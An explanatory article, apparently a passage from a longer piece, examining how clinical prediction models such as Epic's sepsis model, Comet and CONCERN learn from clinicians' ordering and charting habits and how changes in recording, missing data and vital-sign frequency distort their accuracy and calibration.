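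Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and between 0.80 and 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Both AUROCs were higher than the old version's at every site. This is good evidence that the new version depends less on what clinicians have already done.

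The new figures can't be compared directly with the old 0.47, though, because Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, whereas the later study included everyone seen in the emergency department. It is easier to tell sepsis from a sprained wrist than from another serious illness. In Dutta and colleagues' study of 198,494 visits to nine Massachusetts hospitals, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

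The new version also depends on hospital routine in a way that the AUROC doesn't reflect. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, so a hospital that is slow to draw blood will have no usable score for some of its sickest patients during that hour. Following this advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

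In that study, clinicians were also receiving the new version's alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count toward the Sepsis-3 definition and so make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model with its scores hidden from staff. For Sepsis-3, the model's AUROC did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or for intravenous antibiotics. They conclude that performance did not deteriorate significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. In the same analysis, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of accuracy, rose from 0.24 to 0.38.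 That measure tends to rise when sepsis is more common in the group tested, so the restriction may have left a sicker group whose members were harder to tell apart. The lactate result is therefore ambiguous, but it does not support a flat claim that performance was unaffected.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, question the usual method of judging a whole stay by its highest score. They ran the new version silently, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays in another Massachusetts system. Using the highest score from each stay, the AUROC was 0.86. When they tested hour by hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 under the usual method.

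Part of the reason is that most patients without sepsis went home within hours and had little time to reach a high score. In Michigan, the patients with sepsis had less time. The same scoring method can therefore overstate a model's performance in one group of patients and understate it in another. Tuttle and colleagues did not separate scores calculated before clinicians' orders from those calculated after, so their study doesn't show how much of the remaining 0.62 came from clinicians' suspicions.

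### Models that predict the next entry in the record

A newer kind of model learns to predict the next event in a patient's record rather than a single outcome such as sepsis, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) presents Comet, a family of such models from Epic and its research partners. The researchers trained Comet on 115 billion events from 118 million patients in Cosmos, Epic's pooled database of records. Epic now calls the models Curiosity.

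To estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, Comet simulates many possible continuations of the patient's record. If 15 of 60 simulated futures contain a stroke, the estimated risk is 25%. The events include diagnoses, medication orders, billed procedures, visits and laboratory results, but not vital signs or notes. Most of these events are things that clinicians did or decided. Even a laboratory result begins with a decision to test, as a simple formula makes clear:

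P(test and result | history) = P(test | history) × P(result | test, history)

The term on the left is the probability that a particular test with a particular result comes next, given the patient's history. The first term on the right describes clinicians' behaviour. The second describes the patient's physiology, but only among patients whom someone chose to test. Comet is trained to predict both, so learning to recognise when doctors suspect a problem improves its performance in training.

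One experiment by Waxler and colleagues comes close to testing whether Comet merely repeats what clinicians already suspect. They used Comet to predict diagnoses for patients who eventually received one of 18, such as pancreatic or rheumatic disease, at several points in the preceding year. They withheld everything from the visit at which the diagnosis first appeared, except the fact that the visit had begun. For most of the diagnoses, Comet gave more than a quarter of the patients at least a 10% risk of the correct disease weeks in advance.

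But doctors often take several visits to reach such a diagnosis, and the scans and blood tests from earlier visits remained in the record. Waxler and colleagues state that their analysis can't distinguish early detection from a diagnostic work-up already under way. Before diagnosis, Comet was good at predicting cancer and chronic viral hepatitis, but it was hardly better than chance at predicting acute pancreatitis until the day of diagnosis. Either explanation fits these results, since slow diseases leave both abnormal results and earlier investigations in the record, while acute pancreatitis comes on suddenly.

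A test like the Michigan one could show whether Comet only repeats what clinicians already suspect, by keeping only predictions made before the first relevant scan, referral or specialised blood test. No published study appears to have done this for Comet or a similar model. Comet's developers also have not yet tested it on records from a later period than its training data. They split patients at random, so the training and test records came from the same hospitals and years.

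Comet's data can also put events in the wrong order. Cosmos records only the day of a diagnosis, so Comet's developers place it at the start of that day or of the visit, whichever is later. A diagnosis that a doctor reached at 4 p.m. can therefore appear before the 10 a.m. blood test that led to it. A prediction made partway through such a visit could use a diagnosis that nobody had made yet. The diagnosis experiment avoided this problem because it stopped at the start of the visit.

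Repetition can also inflate the results of next-event models. A patient with diabetes will probably have diabetes coded again at the next visit, and correctly predicting that repeat raises a model's score. In *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn that such repeats make performance look better unless researchers score new diagnoses separately. They adjusted their model's training to account for repeated events and tested it on new cases of dementia and knee arthritis.

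*EHRWorld* (2026) describes a model that is given the clinician's actions, so training doesn't reward it for guessing what the clinician will do next. If the action is a blood test, the model is trained only to predict its result, which corresponds to the second term in the formula. If the action is a treatment, the model adds it to the patient's history and predicts no immediate result. However, the history contains every earlier order, so the model can still use a clinician's past suspicions to predict a patient's future results.

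## Why a model fails when recording changes and patients do not

A model that has learned from clinicians' suspicions is reliable only while clinicians act on and record those suspicions in the same way. Jeanselme and colleagues, who designed their DeepJoint model to cope with changes in recording, use five symbols to describe the problem. Mrs Dunn's record at 6 a.m. illustrates them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Mrs Dunn |
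|---|---|---|
| X | The patient's true state: every value staff could have recorded | Her lactate, bilirubin and so on, measured or not |
| O | Which of those values staff did record | Lactate 1, bilirubin 0 |
| E | Time since the last encounter | Three hours since the last blood test |
| X* | The recorded values | Lactate 1.3, bilirubin blank |
| Y | The outcome | Whether she dies before discharge |

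A prediction model's only inputs are X*, O and E. Jeanselme and colleagues define clinical presence shift as a change in the distribution of O and E while the distribution of X, and the relation of Y to X, O and E, stay the same. In such a shift, the same mix of patients arrives with the same prospects, but staff change which patients they measure or when they measure them.

When recording changes, the recorded values X* change because different patients have results. The relation between these values and the outcome also changes, even though the illness behaves as it did before.

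### A new rule for lactate tests

Suppose that out of every 1,000 patients, doctors order a lactate test for the 100 who worry them. Thirty of these 100 die, as do 18 of the other 900. A model whose only input is whether a patient has a lactate order learns to predict a 30% risk for patients with an order and 2% for the rest, so it is perfectly calibrated.

The hospital then makes the test compulsory for everyone with pneumonia. The next 1,000 patients are exactly as ill as the last 1,000, and again 48 die. Three hundred of the new patients are tested only because of the rule, and they account for 9 of the deaths.

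| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among patients with an order | 30 of 100 (30%) | 39 of 400 (9.75%) |
| Deaths among patients without one | 18 of 900 (2%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Deaths the model predicts | 48 | 132 |
| Actual deaths | 48 | 48 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The model now predicts 400 × 30% + 600 × 2% = 132 deaths, nearly three times the real number. If the test itself doesn't affect anyone's survival, the risk that goes with an order is:

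P(death | order) = Σ P(death | *x*) × P(*x* | order)

The sum runs over every kind of patient, *x*. The first factor describes illness and stays the same. The second, the mix of patients who have an order, depends on whom staff test. Before the rule, every patient with an order had worried a doctor, so the risk was 30%. After the rule, only a quarter of patients with an order had worried a doctor, so the risk fell to ¼ × 30% + ¾ × 3% = 9.75%.

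Death rates fell both among patients with a lactate order and among those without one, although nobody's risk had changed. A hospital that looked only at the patients with an order might conclude that its new rule had cut deaths by two thirds. Oncologists call this kind of apparent improvement the Will Rogers phenomenon. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes how more sensitive diagnostic tools can move patients from one cancer stage to another without any change in their health.

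The AUROC hardly reflects the failure. The test used to be ordered for 30 of the 48 patients who died and 70 of the 952 who survived. It is now ordered for 39 of those who die and 361 survivors, so the additional deaths among tested patients offset much of the effect of the additional false alarms. If 15 of the 300 newly tested patients had died, and only 3 of the remaining 600, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.78 even though the model still predicted 132 deaths when 48 occurred. Calibration can therefore be very poor while the AUROC looks tolerable. Staff who respond to any predicted risk above 20% now receive 400 alerts instead of 100, and fewer than one in ten of the flagged patients die, compared with nearly one in three before.

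If a staff shortage instead means that only 50 of the 100 worrying patients have the test, and 15 of those 50 die, the model predicts 34 deaths. This is closer to the actual 48 than the earlier prediction of 132, but the AUROC falls to 0.64 because the model now gives 15 other patients who die a risk of 2% instead of 30%.

Statisticians usually distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not, from concept shift, in which the relation changes. Jeanselme and colleagues point out that a clinical presence shift looks like both at once in the recorded data. Importance weighting, a common correction for covariate shift, retrains the model with extra weight on the past patients who most resemble the new ones. In the lactate example, it would give more weight to past patients with an order, but the death rate among them would still be 30%, so the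 predictions would stay the same. Butler and colleagues describe a similar case, a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment. Weighting does little there, and the solution is to calibrate the measurements.

The formal definition requires the relation of Y to X, O and E to stay fixed. Under real testing rules, this is plausible only if X represents the whole patient, including everything doctors react to that no field in the record can hold. If X were just a list of laboratory values and vital signs, then among patients with identical values, those whom a doctor chose to test would be sicker than the rest, perhaps because they looked grey or confused. A rule that tests people by diagnosis would weaken that difference, changing the relation.

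### What a blank field means

Informative missingness means that the absence of a measurement is itself evidence about the patient, usually that nobody was worried. But the meaning of a blank depends on the setting. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give the example of a patient with a head injury who is too badly hurt to say which medicines they take. They also analysed the records of 678 patients at a trauma centre in Bordeaux. Information on low blood oxygen was missing for 33% of the severely injured patients and 14% of the others, so a blank was a bad sign, even though the paper suggests that staff may skip the oxygen measurement in patients who look well. A model that had learned on a general ward to treat blanks as a sign of low risk would be wrong in that trauma room.

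Catoire and colleagues distinguish two quantities that a model can estimate:

P(Y | recorded values) and P(Y | recorded values, which values are missing)

A model that also uses which values are missing has more information, so in principle it predicts more accurately as long as values go missing for the same reasons. If the reasons change, the extra information can make predictions worse, and this may cancel the gain. Catoire and colleagues did not test how large that effect is, and their Bordeaux results are weak evidence of the gain. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, where lower is better. A separate model for each pattern of missing values scored 0.165, compared with 0.228 for a method that ignored the pattern, but giving every patient the average risk of 21.7% would have scored about 0.170.

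*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) provides better support for the gain. It tested ways to predict bloodstream infections linked to central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. Adding flags for missing values generally worked better than the alternatives. According to the study, this advantage depends on stable recording habits. If a hospital began to judge nurses partly on whether they ticked a box for routine checks, the pattern of ticks and blanks could stop being informative.

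Some records don't show that a value is missing. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a US healthcare provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public health data suggested that between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many of the other patients had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium without the hospital's knowledge.

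If the true share was 80%, about two thirds of the patients without a vaccination mark were vaccinated too. A model trained on these records would learn the risk of a mostly vaccinated group and apply it to everyone without a mark. If the hospital then added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the patients still without a mark would be mostly unvaccinated. The model would underestimate their risk if the vaccine protects against the outcome.

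Zhou and colleagues prove that a change in recording can make a model less accurate than predicting the average outcome for every patient, even when values go missing purely at random. In one of their examples, two fields hold the same quantity, and staff nearly always fill in the second. The best model relies on that field alone. If staff switch to the first field and the software reads the empty one as zero, the model gives almost everyone the same prediction.

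Their other example has two inputs that largely cancel each other out. To use invented numbers, suppose the model adds three times the first input to the second, and the second is roughly minus three times the first. If the first input is left blank and counted as zero, nothing offsets the second. With random variation of size 1 in each part of the example, the model's average squared error is then 10, compared with 2 for predicting the average for everyone. Replacing three with a larger number increases the model's error without limit, while the error from predicting the average stays at 2.

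### Groenwold's simulation

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated a model that uses both a measured value and whether that value is missing. Each of the 20,000 simulated patients has a risk factor P, which doctors can measure, and a risk factor U, which never enters the record. About 34% of patients have the outcome, which depends more on U than on P.

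About half the patients have no measurement of P. The chance that it is missing depends on both P and U, and falls from 95% for a patient with the lowest possible values of both to under 1% for one with the highest. The model uses P, with zero in place of any missing value, and a flag that marks whether the value was missing. Groenwold then applied the model to 20,000 new patients of the same kind, changing only which patients had a measurement.

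| Measurement of P in the new patients | c-statistic | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same habits as in training | 0.699 | 0.4 points too low |
| Everyone measured | 0.663 | 10.4 points too high |
| A random half measured | 0.541 | 2.4 points too low |
| Nobody measured | 0.500 | 15.1 points too low |

When recording habits stayed the same, the model ranked patients better than one that Groenwold trained and tested on complete data, which had a c-statistic of 0.663. Whether P was missing gave information about U that the values of P did not. Measuring P in everyone removed this information, and the model's c-statistic fell to 0.663, the same as that of the complete-data model.

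The overestimate of 10 points has a separate cause. The model had learned what a given value of P meant from patients whom doctors had chosen to measure, who also tended to have a high U. It then applied the same formula to people whom doctors would previously not have measured. Leaving out the flag doesn't prevent this. Groenwold also trained a model without the flag, using only patients with a measurement, and it made the same error.

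When measurement became random, the flag became random too. Half the patients, whatever their real condition, received the low risk that the model had previously given to patients nobody was worried about, and its ranking was little better than guessing. Yet the average predicted risk was only slightly off, because overestimates in one half largely offset underestimates in the other. A hospital that compared only the total numbers of predicted and observed events would have noticed very little.

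Groenwold also tried multiple imputation, which fills each gap with plausible values estimated from the rest of the data. When everyone had a measurement, this model's risks were about 4 points too low, compared with 10 points for the model above. It reached 0.663 when a random half of patients had no measurement, but that result is probably too good. P is the model's only input, so the other information available for filling a gap was the outcome. Groenwold's method used the outcome in training and apparently also in the new patients, whose outcomes a doctor would not yet know.

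Missing values also make it harder to find out how badly a model has failed. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios. In many of them, values went missing for different reasons in the training data and the test data. Refitting the imputation method to the test data helped somewhat, but estimates of the model's performance could still be biased.

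Groenwold uses numbers from one invented population to illustrate what can go wrong. They don't measure how large the errors are in real hospitals.

### Doctors who know what the model uses

Using a model can also change which patients have a measurement. Groenwold gives the example of a general practitioner who rarely measures cholesterol in patients who seem at low risk of heart disease. A model trained on the practice's records learns to treat a missing cholesterol result as a sign of low risk. Once doctors know that cholesterol affects the prediction, they may measure it in many more people. The patients who still have no result might then be mainly those who miss appointments, and a missing result would no longer indicate low risk.

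Groenwold calls this feedback loop the curse of knowing. He expects it to be stronger for a printed score chart, which lists its inputs, than for software that flags high-risk patients without showing staff its inputs.

Sisk and colleagues describe a related loop in models that update their predictions as new data arrive, and hiding the inputs can't prevent it. A high score leads a nurse to check a patient every hour instead of every four. If the model counts measurements, the extra checks raise the score again, although the patient is no worse and the nurse has noticed nothing new. Both loops are plausible, but neither paper measured one in a working hospital.

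### Measuring the same thing differently

Jeanselme and colleagues' definition covers whether and when staff record a value, but not how they measure it. Changing the method alters X* even if every patient still has a result. Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) tested this with real patients in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*. For nine pairs of measurements, they trained models with one version and tested them on the same patients with the other, in both directions, so that nothing else differed.

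One of their models estimates the chance that a growth on or near an ovary is cancerous, using data from 5,914 women. Its inputs include the diameter of the largest solid part, which the original developers capped at 50 mm, so a part of 90 mm counted as 50. Luijken and colleagues considered what would happen if someone forgot the cap. The odds of cancer were about two thirds of what the model predicted, and its predicted risks were too extreme, but its AUROC fell by less than 0.01.

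Another model estimates how likely a patient with bowel cancer is to carry mutations that cause Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition. It counts affected parents, siblings and children, and gives half weight to more distant relatives. When the researchers left out bowel cancer in the distant relatives, as a clinic with a shorter family history form might, the real odds of a mutation were about 1.5 times the predicted odds. The AUROC again fell by less than 0.01.

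Luijken and colleagues' headline results show larger changes in AUROC, of up to 0.08 in either direction, but these come from comparing pregnancy hormone levels in blood and urine in a dataset of only 75 patients. In the two large datasets, no change of measurement shifted the AUROC by as much as 0.01, although several clearly disturbed calibration. Luijken and colleagues expect larger effects on ranking when several measurements change together.

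Introducing a model can itself change how staff measure its inputs. For example, a hospital may tell doctors to use a more precise method than the one used for the training data, and the model's predictions could get worse despite the better measurements.

### When the outcome is also a record entry

So far Y has been death, which is hard to record in two different ways. Many models instead predict an outcome that appears in the data only because a clinician ordered a treatment or a coder chose a code. That recorded outcome can change while the patients stay the same.

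Sometimes the definition of a disease or its diagnosis code changes. Butler and colleagues cite the move from Sepsis-2, which defined sepsis by inflammation, to Sepsis-3, which defines it by failing organs. This changed who counted as a case. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so earlier cases appear in records as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

Coding habits can also change while the definition of a condition stays the same. If coders start to record kidney injury in 12% of patients instead of 8%, a model that predicts 8% on average will seem to underestimate the risk. Retraining the model would make it appear well calibrated again by fitting it to the coders' new habit.

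The error is hardest to see when the same orders are used both as model inputs and to define the outcome, as cultures and antibiotics can be under Sepsis-3. Suppose doctors order both for 80 patients, 60 of whom have failing organs and really do have sepsis, and a model learns that these orders mean a 75% risk. A new protocol then extends both orders to another 80 patients, who have low blood pressure. Sixty of them also have failing organs, but the cause is bleeding or heart disease. The outcome definition still counts these 60 as sepsis, so the 75% prediction looks correct even though only 60 of the 160 patients have sepsis.

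The model predicts 120 cases of sepsis and 120 are recorded, so calibration looks perfect, but only 60 patients have sepsis. In the lactate example, a count of deaths would have exposed the error at once. Here, comparing predictions with recorded cases doesn't expose it, because both counts are too high by 60.

Even the number of deaths a hospital records depends partly on local practice. If a hospital starts transferring dying patients to hospices, it will record fewer deaths, and a model trained on its earlier records will seem to overestimate the risk of death.

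## How often vital signs are measured

Hospital wards set a minimum number of vital-sign checks, and nurses check more often when a patient worries them. The number of readings is therefore a care-process signal, like the timing of a laboratory order, but it comes mainly from nurses. The minimum varies widely. General-ward protocols suggest a check every four to eight hours, according to *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*. At the hospital in *Impact of wearable wireless continuous vital sign monitoring in abdominal surgical patients*, the protocol required one full set every 24 hours. Six sets a day would be routine on Mrs Dunn's ward but a sign that nurses were worried at that hospital.

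The frequency of vital sign measurement can be associated with mortality even where staff measure very little. *Frequency of Vital Signs Monitoring and its Association with Mortality among Adults* covers about 200 patients with severe sepsis on a general ward in Uganda, where the median patient had 1.1 blood pressure readings a day. Each additional daily reading was associated with 2.5 times the odds of death, after adjustment for HIV, anaemia and severity of illness. Staff probably took more readings from the patients who looked worst.

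Some extra readings are required by rules rather than prompted by a nurse's judgement. Many hospitals use an early warning score, a number computed from vital signs and other data to flag patients who are getting worse. When the score is raised, staff must take the next reading sooner, as *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* points out, although busy wards struggle to keep this up. Where staff do follow the rule, the number of readings partly duplicates information already in the abnormal values.

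Collins, Cato and colleagues (2013), in *Relationship Between Nursing Documentation and Mortality*, looked for recording that reflects nurses' judgement. They analysed 15 months of nursing records from a large US teaching hospital, covering 15,000 acute care patients and 145 who had a cardiac arrest, and grouped patients by age and other illnesses. Within 48 hours, patients who died had on average 6.1 to 10 more vital signs recorded than those who survived, and 0.9 to 1.5 more optional comments. No policy requires a comment, so the difference in comments, though smaller, is arguably better evidence that nurses had noticed something.

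### A model built on nurses' concern

Sarah Collins, now Sarah Collins Rossetti, went on to lead the development of CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), an early warning system that uses this signal on purpose. Its inputs in the 2021 version, which Rossetti and colleagues (2021) describe, fall into a few groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Number of readings | Heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation |
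| Pattern of readings | All five taken together, or only one taken |
| Optional comments | A comment attached to any of the five |
| Medicines | An as-needed drug given, a scheduled drug withheld |
| Notes | Whether the nurse wrote one, and whether it mentions any of 21 topics, such as chest pain or general concern |
| Time | Month, weekday, hour, hours since admission |

The model counts most of these separately for common and uncommon hours. The withheld drug is an input because a nurse has to decide whether each dose is still safe. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who withholds metoprolol, which slows the heart, because a patient whose pulse is usually about 90 is now around 60, a rate most scoring systems would not flag.

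A sepsis model adds little if its score only reflects a suspicion that the doctor reading it already has. CONCERN's score also reflects a suspicion, and its designers acknowledge that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk. But the whole team sees the score on the patient list, and the doctor may not know what the nurse has noticed. Rossetti and colleagues (2021) write that other staff rarely look at the comments nurses leave beside vital signs.

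They compared CONCERN with two widely used scores based on the values of vital signs, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). For each score *x* and number of hours *h*, they calculated a likelihood ratio:

L(*x*, *h*) = P(*x* | event in *h* hours) / P(*x* | no event in *h* hours)

A high CONCERN score 48 hours before an event had about the same ratio as a high MEWS or NEWS 6 hours before one. This 42-hour difference is the source of the claim that CONCERN detects deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* repeats that claim.

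The ratio doesn't measure when a patient's first alert appears. Suppose 2% of patients who will have an event have a high CONCERN score 48 hours beforehand, compared with 0.2% of other patients. Six hours beforehand, 30% have a high NEWS, compared with 3% of others. Both ratios are 10, so a high score is equally strong evidence in each case, but at 48 hours CONCERN would have flagged only 2% of the patients who went on to have an event.

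The events also included calls to the hospital's rapid response team. Nurses often make these calls because they are concerned, so the model was partly predicting later actions by the people whose behaviour it had counted. This gives CONCERN an advantage in comparisons with scores that use only physiology.

### The CONCERN trial

A randomised trial of CONCERN, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, provides much stronger evidence. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) report randomly assigning 74 units in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States, 37 to show staff the score and 37 to continue as usual. Each of the two health systems ran the trial for a year, between October 2020 and October 2022. The score was green, yellow or red, and the software updated it every hour from the previous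 24 hours of records.

The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. It left out patients in palliative care and those who had declined resuscitation before any of the trial's outcomes occurred.

| Outcome | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 |
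| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (not significant) |

The death rate was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, which NEJM Journal Watch calculates as one fewer death for every 250 patients. The average stay was about 9% shorter with CONCERN, at 6.6 days instead of 7.2. The adjusted ratio of 0.914 is consistent with this, but the paper's summary reports a reduction of 11.2%.

The increase in intensive care transfers fits the intended mechanism, since a team that learns of a nurse's worry sooner may move the patient sooner. But it also complicates the count of deaths. The trial assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, and 12 of the 21 intensive care units were in the usual-care group. A patient moved from an intervention ward partly because of a red score might therefore die in a usual-care unit. The paper also describes the deaths it counted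 as each patient's first adverse event, which would exclude deaths after a transfer. Either way, extra transfers could lower the deaths attributed to CONCERN units. This is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because the analysis adjusted for time in intensive care and the share of patients transferred differed by only 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.40 for deaths.

The sepsis result is weaker because the trial used the Sepsis-3 definition, under which a change in how often doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics could have altered the number of cases.

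The trial compared a package of score, display and staff training with usual care, and didn't compare counts of readings with the readings themselves. But it gives some evidence that the signal lasts. Developers trained the model on records from 2015 to 2019, and it went into use during a pandemic, when many hospitals were short of nurses. The original protocol allowed for a new version every three months, in case nurses began to chart differently once they knew about the score. After an interim check at the first health system, the researchers decided the model needed no update, and both systems used the same version throughout.

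Rossetti's supplement to the trial describes an automatic check meant to catch changes in recording. It compares the amount of data for each input with past amounts and emails the team if something looks wrong.

### Adding counts to vital signs

In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the counts improve prediction beyond the values alone. They used 63,285 intensive care admissions from a database of 208 US hospitals. The patient died or had a cardiac arrest in 5.4% of these admissions. Each prediction was made 12 hours before that event, or before discharge if there was none, and used the preceding 24 hours of data.

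The researchers compared MEWS with a model that used only how often staff recorded observations and with a model that combined this frequency with MEWS. Their main measure was the F-measure, the harmonic mean of sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients whom a model flags) and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate).

| Model | F-measure | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
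|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 0.16 | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Counts only | 0.19 | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.25 | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

The counts ranked patients as well as the vital signs did, and the two together did better than either. The combined model produced about three false alerts for every true one, compared with seven for MEWS. Part of that improvement probably comes from training, because the researchers fitted the combined model to the data but used MEWS with its standard points and a fixed threshold. Even the combined model missed nearly three quarters of the patients who deteriorated.

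Patients who deteriorated had an average of 37.5 heart rate entries, compared with 24.7 for the others, but the choice of time window may exaggerate this difference. Patients who survived were within 36 hours of discharge, when staff have less reason to check them. A model in daily practice can't rely on a window set by the time of discharge or death, because nobody yet knows when either will happen.

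Wan and colleagues also grouped patients by how the frequency of their readings changed from hour to hour. This did far worse, with an F-measure of 0.06. Either the total number of readings matters more than the pattern, or, as they suggest, the method needed more data points than a day in intensive care provides.

The study provides little evidence about ordinary wards. Its records also had no clock times, so the researchers couldn't separate common from uncommon hours the way CONCERN does.

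### Fewer checks at night

Hospital staff commonly take vital signs every four or five hours, however ill the patient is, according to *Let Sleeping Patients Lie, avoiding unnecessary overnight vitals monitoring*. The night checks wake patients, many of whom are in no danger. Some hospitals have begun to relax this schedule. Axios' *How patients can get better rest in the hospital* (2024) reports that fewer than half of the hospitals on a US honour roll had formal practices to support sleep in 2022.

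In a randomised trial published in 2022, Najafi and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, tested an algorithm that estimated each patient's chance of having normal vital signs overnight. If the estimate reached 90%, the software notified the doctor, who could cancel the night checks. At that threshold the positive predictive value was 94%, according to the trial report as quoted in the American Council on Science and Health's *To Sleep, Perchance to Dream*. About 6 in 100 flagged patients would therefore still have had an abnormal reading.

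Patients in the intervention group had an average of 0.97 checks a night, nearly a third fewer than the 1.41 in the control group. About 5% of each group went to intensive care, and there were 2 emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest with the algorithm and 9 without it, according to a summary by Scaletta, a hospital physician in Denver. The Hospitalist reported that the programme didn't reduce delirium.

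*Sleeping Safely! A Quality Improvement Project to Minimize Nighttime Interruptions* (Lee, Savage and colleagues, 2021) describes how a children's hospital in Virginia used an early warning score to help decide which children could be left to sleep. Eligible children had only passive checks at 4 a.m. and had their routine blood tests at midnight or 6 a.m. instead. When a hospital uses a score to decide which patients to measure, the score also affects the data used to calculate the next one.

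Sleep programmes don't always change how often vital signs are recorded. *Promoting a Sleep-friendly Environment by Minimizing Overnight Room Entries* describes a programme that cut night-time visits to children's rooms by 16% but produced no lasting change in vital-sign checks. The hospital couldn't remove four-hourly checks as the default in its admission orders, and doctors worried about missing early signs of decline.

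### Monitors that record every few minutes

Wearable monitors instead increase the number of measurements. In the study of abdominal surgery patients, a chest patch sent heart rate and breathing rate to the monitoring software every five minutes, or 288 readings of each a day. The software combined them into a partial MEWS every hour, while nurses still took the full set of vital signs by hand once a day.

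Rossetti and colleagues (2021) explain that breathing rate is the only vital sign staff measure by hand in patients who aren't on a ventilator, which affects how to interpret the frequency of readings. Once a patch measures it automatically, the number of readings no longer shows how often a nurse checked it at the bedside. This is awkward for a model like CONCERN, which uses how often nurses record vital signs.

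Rossetti and colleagues (2021) expect data from monitors to reduce manual entries, and nurses to respond by adding more comments. They say they will adapt CONCERN as these habits change. If their predictions are right, comments and withheld medicines will remain useful inputs for longer than counts of readings.

### Effects on an early warning score

No published study appears to have measured the accuracy of a ward's early warning score before and after the ward made either change. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* comes closest, but it compares the two kinds of scoring on a patient data model. *Pilot study for the development of an automatically generated and wearable-based early warning system*, from Switzerland, compared scores that used wristband readings with scores from charted vital signs over three days. The effects described here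 are therefore inferred from how such scores work.

Suppose a ward checks everyone's vital signs every four hours, then either drops the midnight and 4 a.m. checks for stable patients or gives everyone a monitor. Suppose also that each reading has a 1% chance of pushing a stable patient's score over the alert threshold by accident.

| | Every four hours | No checks at midnight or 4 a.m. | Every five minutes |
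|---|---|---|---|
| Readings in 24 hours | 6 | 4 | 288 |
| Longest gap | 4 hours | 12 hours | 5 minutes |
| Chance of a false alert in 24 hours | 6% | 4% | 94% |

The number of readings is the input most vulnerable to a change in how often vital signs are measured. A model might multiply the odds of deterioration by 1.2 for each set of readings above six and divide them by 1.2 for each set below. If the ward dropped two night checks for every patient, someone with a true risk of 10% would get a prediction of about 7%. If doctors drop the checks only for patients they judge stable, the lower prediction is partly justified, and the count may even separate sick patients from well ones better than before. The patients in danger are those whom the doctor or algorithm wrongly judged safe, because they get fewer readings and the low count further reduces their predicted risk.

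A 4 a.m. reading also changes meaning. It used to be routine, but now it shows that staff thought the patient needed checking at that hour. A model with a fixed list of common measurement hours would still treat it as routine.

With monitors, the same formula would put every patient's risk at practically 100%. The CONCERN trial used decision trees, whose errors would be less extreme. If the highest branch for heart rate is "more than 12 readings", all patients end up in it and receive the risk the model learned for the few who used to worry a nurse. A nurse's extra reading then raises the count from 288 to 289 and doesn't change the prediction. But if the hospital keeps the monitor's data in separate software and nurses stop entering readings by hand, the count in the EHR falls to zero and every patient appears to be at low risk.

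The time since the last reading is vulnerable for the same reason. If a patient's night checks were dropped, it would be 11 hours at 7 a.m. instead of 3, and a model that has learned to associate long gaps with unworried staff would lower its estimate of the patient's risk. With a monitor, the gap is never more than five minutes unless the patch comes loose, so a long gap would be a sign of a technical fault.

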